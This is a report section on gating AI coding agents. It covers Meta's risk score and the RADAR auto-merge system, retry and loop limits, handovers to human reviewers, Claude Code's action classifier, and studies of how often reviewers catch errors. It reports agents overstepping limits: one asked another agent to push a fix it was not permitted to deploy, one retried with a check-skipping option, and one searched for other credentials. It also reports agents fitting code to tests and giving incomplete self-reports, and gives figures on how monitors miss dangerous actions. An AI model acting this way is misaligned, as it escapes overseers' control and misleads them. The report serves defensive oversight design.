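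Recent patches make an agent's record look better than it is, because they have had little time to fail. The record may also stop applying when the agent's model changes. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that investigated incidents but had no permission to deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, it asked another agent, on its own initiative, to push a fix. A human review gate stopped this, but the earlier model's record would have given little warning.

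Some faults cause neither a revert nor an incident, so people have to look for them. Anthropic's staff review a sample of the patches its automated reviewers approve, and riskier patches are more likely to be chosen. This finds more of the serious faults for the same amount of reading, but a team has to correct for the uneven sampling when it estimates the overall error rate.

### Meta's risk score

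Meta has trained models to predict harm directly. Its Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a patch (a "diff" at Meta) is to cause a serious incident in the live system, not how likely it is to be wrong.

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) compared several versions of the score on past patches, some of which had caused incidents. The version in use at the time combined about a dozen facts, such as the number of files changed, the patch author's experience with those files and whether the files belonged to a critical service. It did not take the code itself as input, so it might flag a patch that only added comments because an earlier patch to the same file had caused an incident. The best version was a language model that Meta had trained on its own past patches. The table shows what share of incidents each version would have caught.

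| Patches held back | Incidents caught by the version in use | Incidents caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 26% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 42% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 89% |

If Meta held back the riskier half of all patches, the other half would still cause about 11 percent of the incidents. Patches in that safer half caused incidents about one-eighth as often as the riskier ones.

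Meta first used the score to relax code freezes, when teams stop releasing changes during periods such as holidays. Meta (2025) reports that during one major event in 2024, developers released more than 10,000 patches that a freeze would previously have blocked, with minimal effect on the live system. It also notes that configuration changes cause many of its incidents, so a gate that checks only code misses a large source of harm.

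*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a similar model at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, where about 5 percent of patches had caused incidents. In a test on data from 2024, the model caught 78.8 percent of the risky patches. At those rates, about 50 of every 1,000 patches would cause incidents, and the model would clear about 11 of them.

Meta also uses its score to direct extra attention to the riskiest 5 percent of patches. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial on more than 15,000 of these patches. For the treatment group, the system added a reviewer and warned patch authors who tried to merge without an expert's approval. Patch authors could also clear the warning by adding a safe way to switch the change off, which reduces the harm of an error instead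 of its likelihood. The share of patches whose final version fell below the high-risk line rose by 9.56 percent, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45 percent. Because the trial was randomized, the new procedure very likely caused the improvement in predicted risk, but a lower score does not guarantee fewer incidents.

### RADAR, gate by gate

Meta's RADAR system uses the score to help decide which patches can merge without a human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the review backlog that led to RADAR. In a year, the amount of code per human-merged patch rose by 106 percent and the number of patches per developer rose by 51 percent. Agents accounted for more than 80 percent of the growth in patches. If both figures cover the same work, each developer now produces about three times as much code as a year earlier. The share of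 patches that reviewers handled within 24 hours fell, and in some large groups thousands of patches were waiting.

Many of the agent-written patches come from runbooks, preset prompts for one type of task, such as removing code that nothing uses. A patch from a runbook has to get through seven gates:

1. **Source of the change.** The runbook must be one that Meta has admitted to the system. Patches to open-source code, to code covered by US financial-reporting law or to code that requires an additional review always go to a person. Scripts that follow fixed rules have an easier path, because Meta approves the script once instead of examining every patch.

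2. **Track record.** Over the previous 60 days, the runbook must have caused no incidents and had few reverts and few rejections by people. It must also have merged a minimum number of patches. Meta excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that agents do not change the testing infrastructure without human oversight.

3. **Predicted risk.** For runbooks with a strong safety record, the patch must be in the safest 50 percent by Diff Risk Score. For other automated sources, it must be in the safest 20 percent. Organizations within Meta can change these limits, and one of them effectively skips this gate for automated patches.

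4. **Model review.** A language model reads the code and classifies each change. Safe types include formatting and the removal of unused code, while warning signs include logic errors and security holes. One warning sign sends the patch to a person, as does a confidence score below 8 out of 10.

5. **Deterministic checks.** The patch must pass automated checks with fixed rules. Before submitting it, the agent has already worked in a sandbox and retried after any build, test or static-analysis errors.

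6. **Daily cap.** Each runbook has a limit of between 10 and 2,000 patches a day, depending on its record.

7. **Time for objections.** An approved patch waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it.

Execution feedback has a fairly small role in RADAR, which selects patches mostly by the kind of task that produced them, the results of earlier patches from the same runbook and the harm the risk model predicts. The fourth gate uses a model's stated confidence, which was a poor signal in the experiments described earlier. Adams and colleagues do not report how well it separates good patches from bad ones. An unreliable confidence score matters less in RADAR because a high score cannot override a warning sign or a failure at another gate.

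The daily cap limits how much damage a runbook can do before someone notices. The waiting period helps only if people look at the queue. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 patches in a day, and at its overall merge rate about 15,000 of those would be merged, far more than anyone is likely to read.

### What RADAR's safety figures can support

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 patches and merged 331,720 of them, or 62 percent. Its patches had one-third the revert rate of other patches and one-fiftieth the incident rate. RADAR selects patches that were already unlikely to cause trouble, so these ratios don't measure how much safer it makes a patch. If a system merged the half of patches that the 2024 risk score rated safer, without reading them, that half would already have about one-eighth the incident rate of the rest. RADAR also excludes sensitive code and concentrates on routine tasks, which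 should lower the rate further.

Developers reverted RADAR's patches a third as often as other patches, but the faults very rarely caused an incident. The gap between the two figures suggests that RADAR selects more strongly for low harm than for correctness, because reverts and incidents might have fallen by similar amounts if its patches were only less likely to be wrong.

The rates may also look better than they are because Adams and colleagues calculate them out of all the patches that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not merge. A patch that nobody merges can't cause an incident or need a revert. If none of the 204,000 were ever merged, the revert rate among merged patches would be about 54 percent of the rate elsewhere, and the incident rate about one thirty-first. The true figures are probably between these and the reported ones, since people may have merged many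 of those patches after reviewing them.

Meta's experts examined all the incidents and concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This bears more directly on whether skipping review did harm, because review could have prevented the damage only by catching the problems. However, the experts already knew what had gone wrong when they made this judgment.

During the rollout, Meta relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25 percent of patches to the safest 50 percent. RADAR's approval rate then reached 60.31 percent, but Adams and colleagues do not give the earlier rate. They conclude that safety did not get worse, but they report reverts and incidents only for the whole period, so low rates before the change could mask higher rates after it. They also acknowledge that Meta may have changed the models, the validation rules or the mix of eligible patches at about the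 same time.

The paper also cautions that developers may fix a fault without recording an incident, and that people use AI in patches that count as human-written. It adds that Meta has unusually extensive automated testing and releases its changes in stages, so a company without these safeguards might get worse results from the same gates.

The time savings are also uncertain. The paper reports that the median time to close a patch fell by "over 330%", but a time cannot fall by more than 100 percent. The more usable figure is a 35 percent reduction in median review time compared with patches that people reviewed, though this may partly reflect the choice of simple patches, which people would also have reviewed faster than average.

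A stronger test would take patches that RADAR was about to merge, send a random share to human reviewers, and compare what happened afterwards to the two groups. Meta has already randomized review procedures in the trial by Paraspatki and colleagues. Incidents are probably too rare among such patches to show a difference quickly, so the comparison would have to start with reverts and the faults reviewers found.

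## Stopping the agent and handing the case to a person

RADAR acts on finished patches, but a gate can also stop an agent that is still working. An early stop can prevent hours of useless retries and damage that a later review could not undo. It can also leave a database half converted or interrupt a run that was about to succeed.

### From a failed check to a question

Under such a gate, the harness checks the agent's work. If a check fails, the harness returns the error and the agent tries again. If the retries don't fix the problem, the harness pauses the agent, saves its work and sends the case to a person. That person either lets the agent resume or ends the task, in which case the harness restores the original code.

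Jarmak recommends tracking the task separately from the attempts at it. If a retry might fix a failure, the harness starts a new attempt at the same task. If not, the team's policy for the task determines what happens next. When an agent says it has finished, the attempt is ready for checking, but the task is complete only when there is independent evidence that it is.

The pause must also actually stop the agent. Jarmak contrasts effective gates with advisory ones, which record a reviewer's rejection but let the agent continue. A team can test its gate by rejecting a harmless patch and then trying to merge it. When a person takes over a task, the old agent may keep running as if it still owned the task. Jarmak proposes numbering each transfer of ownership and having the protected system refuse any change that carries an old number.

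### How many retries to allow

Each failed attempt makes it more likely that the agent can't do the task. Suppose an agent can solve 80 percent of its tasks, with a 50 percent chance of success on each attempt. It can't solve the other 20 percent, but each attempt at them has a 5 percent chance of passing the tests anyway. The table shows what to expect from an attempt if all the earlier ones failed.

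| Attempt | Chance that it solves the task | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2% |
| 2 | 34% | 5% |
| 4 | 18% | 15% |
| 6 | 7% | 38% |
| 8 | 2% | 69% |

The limit on retries should be lower than a cost comparison alone would justify. If a retry costs $1 and asking a person costs $20, a retry seems worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above 5 percent, which allows six attempts. But by the sixth attempt, more than a third of the passes are wrong, so the gate should also treat a pass on that attempt as weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

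Real attempts are not independent. A clear error message can make the second attempt better than the first, while an agent that has settled on a wrong approach may do worse. A team can replace these invented figures with its own by recording how often each successive attempt produces a correct patch.

### Detecting a loop

A fixed limit on attempts is crude, because it treats an agent that repairs ten more tests at every attempt like one that keeps making the same mistake. The harness can treat a repeated error, or an attempt in which no new test passes, as a sign of a loop. Before comparing error messages, it should remove details that change from run to run, such as times, line numbers and the names of temporary files. It should also rerun a failing test that may be flaky before counting the failure.

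The harness should count an attempt as progress only if it beats the best result so far. If it compares each result only with the previous one, an agent that breaks one test while fixing another, then does the reverse, can seem to improve at every second attempt.

The harness has to do the counting because agents often continue when they should stop. Chen and colleagues found this when agents faced barriers that only outside help could remove. A fall in the agent's confidence can't replace the count, because it barely distinguished failing runs from successful ones in experiments by Kaddour and colleagues. *Autonomous PR Review Loop*, the documentation of a personal project, describes one program that counts the rounds and decides whether to continue, without ever editing code, and another that makes the edits.

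Under the following rule, the case goes to a stronger model after two attempts in a row without progress, and to a person if that model also stalls. The rule assumes that the agent works in a sandbox on a project with 200 tests.

```
attempts = 0       # attempts since the last human answer
stalled  = 0       # attempts in a row without a new best result
fewest   = 201     # fewest failing tests so far
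model    = standard

repeat:
    the agent edits the code
    the harness runs all 200 tests
    attempts = attempts + 1

    if no test fails:
        send the patch to the review gate and stop

    if failing tests < fewest:
        fewest = failing tests
        stalled = 0
        save a checkpoint
    else:
        stalled = stalled + 1

    if attempts = 10, or (stalled = 2 and model = stronger):
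        restore the checkpoint, pause and ask a person
        if the answer is "abandon": restore the original code and stop
        attempts = 0, stalled = 0
    else if stalled = 2:
        restore the checkpoint
        model = stronger, stalled = 0

    give the agent the errors and any human answer
```

Suppose the task is like the graph-database upgrade, where adding one to the largest storable integer now raises an error. An old test requires a sum, but the team's test for the new version requires the error, so no code can pass both.

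| Attempt | Model | Failing tests | Stalled attempts | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | 6 | 0 | Save a checkpoint and retry |
| 2 | Standard | 3 | 0 | Save a checkpoint and retry |
| 3 | Standard | 3 | 1 | Retry |
| 4 | Standard | 5 | 2 | Restore attempt 2 and switch models |
| 5 | Stronger | 1 (the old test) | 0 | Save a checkpoint and retry |
| 6 | Stronger | 1 (the new test) | 1 | Retry |
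| 7 | Stronger | 1 (the old test) | 2 | Restore attempt 5 and ask a person |

The reviewer replies that the new error is correct and approves a change to the old test. The agent resumes, passes all 200 tests on the eighth attempt, and the patch goes to the review gate.

A large rewrite may break 40 tests before it repairs any, so this rule would interrupt it too soon unless the team allowed more stalled attempts for such work. The rule also doesn't catch a wrong patch that passes the tests. If the project had only the old test, the agent could have written extra code to preserve the sum, as both agents did in DepBench, and nobody would have been asked which behavior was right.

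### Trying a stronger model first

A stronger model costs more than a retry but usually less than a person's time. Whether it helps depends on why the agent failed. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) distinguishes failures caused by a hard issue, a weak model and chance. After an unlucky run, starting over with the same model may be enough. A stronger model helps if the first one wasn't capable enough, but it can't resolve a contradiction between two tests.

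The paper recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing actions over the same number of attempts. In the run above, the stronger model reduced the failing tests from three to one on its first attempt. To learn whether the switch was worth paying for, the team would have to give the standard model the same number of extra attempts on similar tasks.

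Advice from the agent's own model is cheaper than help from a stronger model and may work as well. Li and colleagues compared four ways of correcting an agent during a run, including having a stronger model write the next action. The most reliable was advice from the agent's own model after it had read a note on common failure patterns from earlier tasks. The stronger model wrote only one action in this experiment, so handing it the whole task could give a different result.

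### Stopping at a safe point

Suppose an agent is moving a million customers' phone numbers to a new database table and deletes each number from the old table after copying it. If the harness stops the agent after 400,000 customers, the old version of the software is missing 400,000 numbers and the new version is missing 600,000. Finishing the job or undoing it would be better than stopping there.

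A safer plan keeps the software working throughout:

1. Create the new table, and have the software save any new or changed number in both tables.
2. Copy the existing numbers in batches of 10,000, recording each completed batch.
3. Compare the two tables.
4. Switch the software to read from the new table, while still saving to both.
5. Delete the old table.

The harness can stop the agent between any two batches, because the old table is still complete and another agent can continue from the last recorded batch. The team can still switch back after the fourth step. The fifth step cannot be undone, so the harness should require a person's approval just before it, however well the tests have gone.

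For code, a checkpoint can be as simple as a commit, a saved version in the project's history. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) advises developers to commit before the tool fixes review findings in the background, because its rewind command may miss those edits. The agent must not be able to destroy the checkpoint. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database, and Jarmak recommends keeping the means of recovery where the failure it is meant to repair cannot affect it.

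Actions in other systems need a record too. Suppose an agent sends a customer a refund, and the harness crashes before recording it. A replacement agent might send the refund again. In the design Jarmak describes, the harness records the intended action with a unique identifier before sending the request. The replacement then repeats the request with the same identifier, so the payment service can recognize it and return the first result. If the service can't do this, someone has to find out whether the customer has been paid.

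### What the reviewer should receive

A message that says only "tests failing, please review" leaves the reviewer to reconstruct the whole run. Gibbs (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, recommends putting the requirements, code, check results and unresolved questions together. For the run above, the handover could look like this:

| What the reviewer needs | In this case |
|---|---|
| The question | Should adding one to the largest integer return the old sum or raise the new error? |
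| The failing evidence | The old test expects a sum and the new test expects an error. The other 198 tests pass. |
| What the agent tried | Seven attempts with two models. The last three alternated between the two tests. |
| The options and their consequences | Keep the sum: existing callers still work, but the service needs extra code. Accept the error: the service matches the new library, but callers must handle the error. Abandon: the service stays on the old version. |
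| The state of the work | The harness has saved attempt 5. The agent has deployed nothing and changed no live data. |

Someone who knows the service may be able to answer the agent's question in a minute without reading the patch. The options should also allow a different answer, in case the agent has misunderstood the problem and asked the wrong question.

The harness should fill in the test results, the history and the state of the work from its own logs. Agents often leave gaps when they report these themselves, as Chen and colleagues found, and may make a bad decision sound reasonable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a safety check that never receives the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to approve a dangerous action. A human reviewer does need the agent's explanation, but should be able to compare it with the logs.

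The code may change while the agent waits, so when a paused task resumes, the harness needs to repeat the checks on the latest version of the code with the agent's patch applied. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a merge queue that does this before merging. If nobody answers, the harness should leave the task paused or abandon it rather than treat the lack of an answer as approval.

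### Spotify's agents: drop the work

As Spotify described them in December 2025, its background agents stop without asking a question. The agent has a single tool for checking its work and isn't told what the tool runs. The harness chooses the checks, called verifiers, based on the contents of the project. For example, it runs the Maven verifier if it finds the configuration file for Maven, a Java build tool. The verifiers return only the most relevant error messages, or a very short message if everything passes, so the agent doesn't have to read long logs.

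The verifiers are hidden in a narrower sense than the hidden tests in the earlier experiments. Spotify's agent doesn't need to know how to run the build, which makes its job simpler. But it can read the project's code, and this setup doesn't prevent it from writing code to fit the tests.

When the agent tries to finish, the harness runs all the relevant verifiers again and opens no pull request if one fails. The model judge runs last, and most often vetoes patches because the agent went beyond its instructions, for example by refactoring code nobody had asked it to change. It vetoes a quarter of sessions and half of those recover, so about 125 of every 1,000 sessions are vetoed and don't recover. If some vetoes were mistaken, the agent may have made some correct patches worse in response, and some of the sessions that didn't recover may have produced good patches.

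This harness can safely abandon a task because the agent has little access. The agent runs in a container, edits files and calls the verifiers, while other software pushes the code and handles communication with users. Stopping the agent halfway leaves nothing to repair outside the container. The main loss is that a developer may have to make the change by hand. The same policy would be dangerous for an agent halfway through moving live customer data.

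### Claude Code: count the refusals

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an automatic mode in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of a person. The agent can read files and edit code inside the project without approval, but the classifier checks riskier actions, such as most shell commands, before they run. In a case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried with an option that skips such checks. The classifier should block that retry. It should also block an agent from searching for other credentials after an access error, which is close to what happened at PocketOS.

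After a block, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the restriction. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and hands the case to a person. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the tool then returns to manual approval, although Anthropic's own study found that people miss most of the dangerous commands when they approve them manually. If nobody is available, as in an automated job, the process ends.

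The rule counts how often the agent is denied permission to act and treats these refusals as evidence of trouble. Refusals are weak evidence about whether the code is correct, but an agent that is refused repeatedly may lack something it needs or may have misunderstood the task, and a person can help in both cases.

False alarms alone would rarely trigger the rule. In a test on 10,000 real actions, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. At that rate, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 blocks, and three consecutive blocks would be extremely unlikely if the errors were independent. However, the classifier could misjudge every step of an unusual but legitimate task. Manual approval is a sensible fallback in that case, since the user can allow the blocked actions.

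The limit gives weaker protection against dangerous actions. The classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that exceeded the agent's instructions. If its misses were independent, an agent that tried three such actions would get at least one past the classifier 43 percent of the time. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, so it may now miss fewer. Most of the protection still comes from blocking each action rather than from the limit.

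Counting refusals also doesn't detect an ordinary coding loop. An agent could rewrite the same function 50 times inside the project without a single refusal, so a harness also needs a limit on stalled attempts.

### A pull request with fifty rounds of review

Loops can also form between two agents. On the Claude Code team, AI reviewers look for bugs in every pull request, other agents vote on each finding, and any open finding blocks the merge. The author's agent then fixes the findings, and the reviewers check the new version. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that one pull request went through more than 50 such rounds overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

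InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) also mentions the fifty rounds, and reports that a reviewer was spending most of its effort on code that existed before the change. That could keep a loop going. Suppose a review starts with ten findings, and three in ten fixes create a new problem. The findings fall to three, then to about one, and the loop soon ends. But if the reviewer also raises two new findings about old code in every round, the number of findings settles at about three and never reaches zero.

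Reviewers can also agree on a problem but disagree about the solution. Contrast Security's *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree* describes an experiment in which such a disagreement lasted three rounds and took about half an hour of agent time. The company recommends stopping when reviewers fail to converge in this way. Another round will probably repeat the argument, but a person can settle it by choosing one solution.

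However, more rounds of review can help. Paddo used several models to review a change to a payment system, and each round found more bugs in the refund handling. Many were genuine, though some may have come from the previous round's fixes. Imbue (2026) also found mixed results when it tested automatic review followed by automatic fixes. Some fixes solved the original problem, while others made substantial changes that the benchmark's tests did not detect, and the company warns that AI review can make correct code worse. Reaching the round limit should therefore never count as approval. The harness should keep the best earlier version and send the open findings to a person.

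A time limit alone would not have prevented the fifty rounds, which took only one night. Claude Code's `/ship` command, according to Osmani, can work on failing checks and review comments for up to seven days. The command also won't commit changes to files that set rules for the agent or the project's automated checks, so an agent stuck in a loop can't use it to escape by weakening those rules.

### When a good alarm makes results worse

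An escalation gate might work better if it predicted failure more accurately. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small model trained to predict from an agent's steps whether the run would fail. The model predicted failure well, with an AUROC of 0.94. When the estimated chance of failure passed 60 percent, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning.

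On HotpotQA questions, no version of this did better than leaving the agents alone. GLM-4.7's success rate stayed at 70 percent in the best case, Qwen-3-8B's fell from 57 to 55 percent, and MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 64 to 38.5 percent.

The result depends on three rates:

- p, the share of runs that fail without intervention
- r, the share of those failing runs that the intervention rescues
- d, the share of otherwise successful runs that it spoils

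The change in the success rate is

change = p × r − (1 − p) × d

so intervention helps only if

p > d / (r + d)

In a trial on 50 simulated household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89 percent of the time. The intervention turned about 12 percent of the failing runs into successes and about 56 percent of the successful runs into failures. At those rates, it would help only if the failure rate was above 82 percent, so the rule predicted a gain. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 percentage points.

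An intervention can become harmful as the agent improves. Suppose it rescues 20 percent of the runs that would have failed and spoils 10 percent of those that would have succeeded. If the agent fails 40 percent of the time on its own, the intervention raises the success rate by 2 percentage points. If the agent fails only 20 percent of the time, the intervention lowers the success rate by 4 points, even though the alarm is as accurate as before.

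Most of the damage on HotpotQA came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent often already had the right answer. The alarm's accuracy made little difference. With Qwen-3-8B, the agent succeeded 51 percent of the time with the trained model's alarms and 49 percent with random alarms at the same frequency. An alarm that fired only on runs that would fail would have added 4 to 8 points, while always picking the better of two finished runs would have added 7 to 11.

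In Li and colleagues' experiment with corrections at every step, which covered about 82,000 corrected runs, the signals that best identified failing runs differed from those that best identified where to intervene. In runs that a correction could rescue, the first step that looked wrong usually came in the last third, but the most useful place to intervene was in the middle.

They also found that intervention can work. They trained a monitor on the measured effect of each correction and limited how many successful runs it could disturb. The monitor improved results in all 12 combinations of benchmark, agent and timing, by 7.8 points on average. On AppWorld with the model Gemma, it raised task completion from 69.0 to 73.4 percent when it reviewed finished runs. With the same monitor trained only to predict failure, task completion was 69.3 percent. However, training on the effects of corrections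 takes a lot of computation because the agent must be rerun from every step.

Predicting failure can still save computation if the harness abandons poor runs early. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a method that restarts unpromising runs and uses 14.6 to 20.4 percent fewer tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), while wrongly stopping 5 percent of runs that would have succeeded. But a predictor can score well just by recognizing hard tasks. That helps in deciding whether to start a task, as Google's first gate does, but not which of two runs at the same task to interrupt. A fairer test compares successful and failed runs by the same model at the same task.

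None of these experiments involved a human reviewer, and the agents in Vasudev and colleagues' study did no software engineering. Pausing an agent for review may do less harm than correcting it automatically. If the harness preserves the agent's exact state and the reviewer tells it to continue, a run that would have succeeded is only delayed. A mistaken instruction from the reviewer could still make the run fail.

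Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial of 50 to 100 tasks, with and without the intervention, before using it widely. A team can test escalation the same way in a sandbox. Of the runs that set off the alarm, the harness would pause a random half for a person to review and let the rest continue. The team would then compare how many in each group end in a correct patch.

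## How well reviewers catch errors, and what review costs

In two experiments from 2026, reviewers caught 14 percent of dangerous commands and 39 percent of faulty code that had passed its checks. Most of the examples so far assumed a reviewer who catches every error.

### Approving commands

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how well people catch dangerous commands when Claude Code asks for permission to run them. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

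Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused to approve a dangerous command. The classifier that replaces human approval in Claude Code's automatic mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both checks would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. A team that puts a person behind an automated check should therefore measure how many of the check's misses the person catches, because that rate can be much lower than the person's overall catch rate.

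In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes. Most commands are harmless, so someone who read every prompt might approve just as many. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, rather than because they found an error. Still, the contrast suggests that people think harder about what they want done than about whether to allow a shell command.

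Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results when it made automatic mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer might look harder at a command that could delete their own files. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

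Approving a command is also a different task from reviewing a patch, and people who are careful with one may not be careful with the other. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. That difference could be due to chance. The 13.6 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how many wrong patches a reviewer would catch.

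### Reviewing code that passes its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran an experiment closer to patch review. They had 36 people each work on six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was wrong but passed the supplied checks. According to the instructions, these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 attempts at these two tasks (39 percent). In 79 percent of the attempts where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

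In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants went beyond the required checks, but what they did often could not have exposed the fault. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the fault, they never produced evidence that could have exposed it. In another five, they produced the evidence but did not see what it meant.

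These results suggest that a handover should list the requirements that no test covers, so that the reviewer knows where to look, although the experiment did not test this. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden faults, compared with 17 percent for beginners, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Professional reviewers who know their own codebase may do better than these participants, but real patches are longer and harder to follow.

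In interviews, experienced developers described relying on test results in much the same way. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 developers about how they oversee agents. The researchers identified four shortcuts that these developers used when reviewing finished work:

- They took the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
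- They took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the programming language or library.

One developer argued that, with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the source code. Several recognized that this depends on the tests' quality, and one read every line. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the four shortcuts may not be equally common elsewhere.

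Reviewers who rely on test results depend on the same signal they are supposed to correct. In the earlier example of 1,000 patches, 140 wrong patches passed the tests. A reviewer who approves whatever passes will approve all 140, however many hours the team spends on review. Another developer in the interviews gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement offers little protection when both agents make the same mistake.

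### Automation bias and rare errors

Psychologists call overreliance on automated systems automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that distinguishes two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, as when a reviewer approves a faulty patch because the tests passed. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong advice, as when a reviewer rejects a correct patch because a flaky test failed.

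Reviewers may be especially likely to trust an agent's work when its tests pass. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias among doctors is reportedly strongest when the machine labels a case normal. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that experts and novices alike are more likely to monitor a system too little when it is highly reliable.

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50 to 1 percent, the share of targets they missed rose from 7 to 30 percent.

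Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same effect in a hospital. Over nine months, they inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a breast-screening service. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers in their normal work, where cancer was rare.

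These experiments involved looking at images, and reading code may be different. If code review works similarly, reviewers will miss a larger share of wrong patches as agents improve and mistakes become less common. A good gate can partly offset this by sending reviewers patches that are more likely to be wrong. In the earlier risk–coverage example, 26 percent of all patches were wrong, compared with 42 percent of those sent for review at the cheapest setting.

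Repeated exposure to agents' work may also make reviewers less careful. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent between their earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over a similar period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, and better code would also bring more approvals and fewer comments. Separating the two explanations would require giving reviewers patches with known faults at different times.

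A visible failure seems to restore attention only briefly. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed its checks. When a task with correct code came between the failed task and the hidden fault, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence.

### The growing workload

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out to double merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached its target after ten months, and by then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests. Reviewers increasingly approved changes without commenting, but the rates of reverts and later fixes stayed flat, which suggests lighter review did little visible harm. Those measures include only faults that someone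 noticed, so hidden faults may still have increased.

Pressure on reviewers appears to be common. A 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publication for software managers, found that 45 percent considered review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits from that answer, but Meta's growing backlog also suggests that reviewers are overloaded. Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 11 percent of respondents said they were mostly checking that AI-written code runs and passes its tests.

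Suppose an organization's agents produce 1,000 changes a day and each review takes ten minutes. Reviewing every change would take about 167 hours a day. Reviewing 20 percent would take about 33 hours, or roughly four people's working days, and reviewing 5 percent about eight hours.

The best amount of review depends on what share of errors reviewers catch. The table applies the cost rule to the catch rates from the two experiments, again assuming that a review costs $20 and an error costs $400. The results are only illustrative, because most of these rates come from people approving commands and none comes from people reviewing real patches.

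| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Review if the chance of being correct is below |
|---|---|
| 100% (perfect reviewer) | 0.95 |
| 39% (hidden faults in short programs) | 0.87 |
| 17% (dangerous commands early in a session) | 0.71 |
| 13.6% (dangerous commands overall) | 0.63 |
| 5% (dangerous commands after 50 prompts) | No review is worthwhile |

At a catch rate of 13.6 percent, a patch with a 63 percent chance of being correct is at the threshold where a $20 review breaks even. The patch's expected damage is about $147, and the review would prevent about $20 of that.

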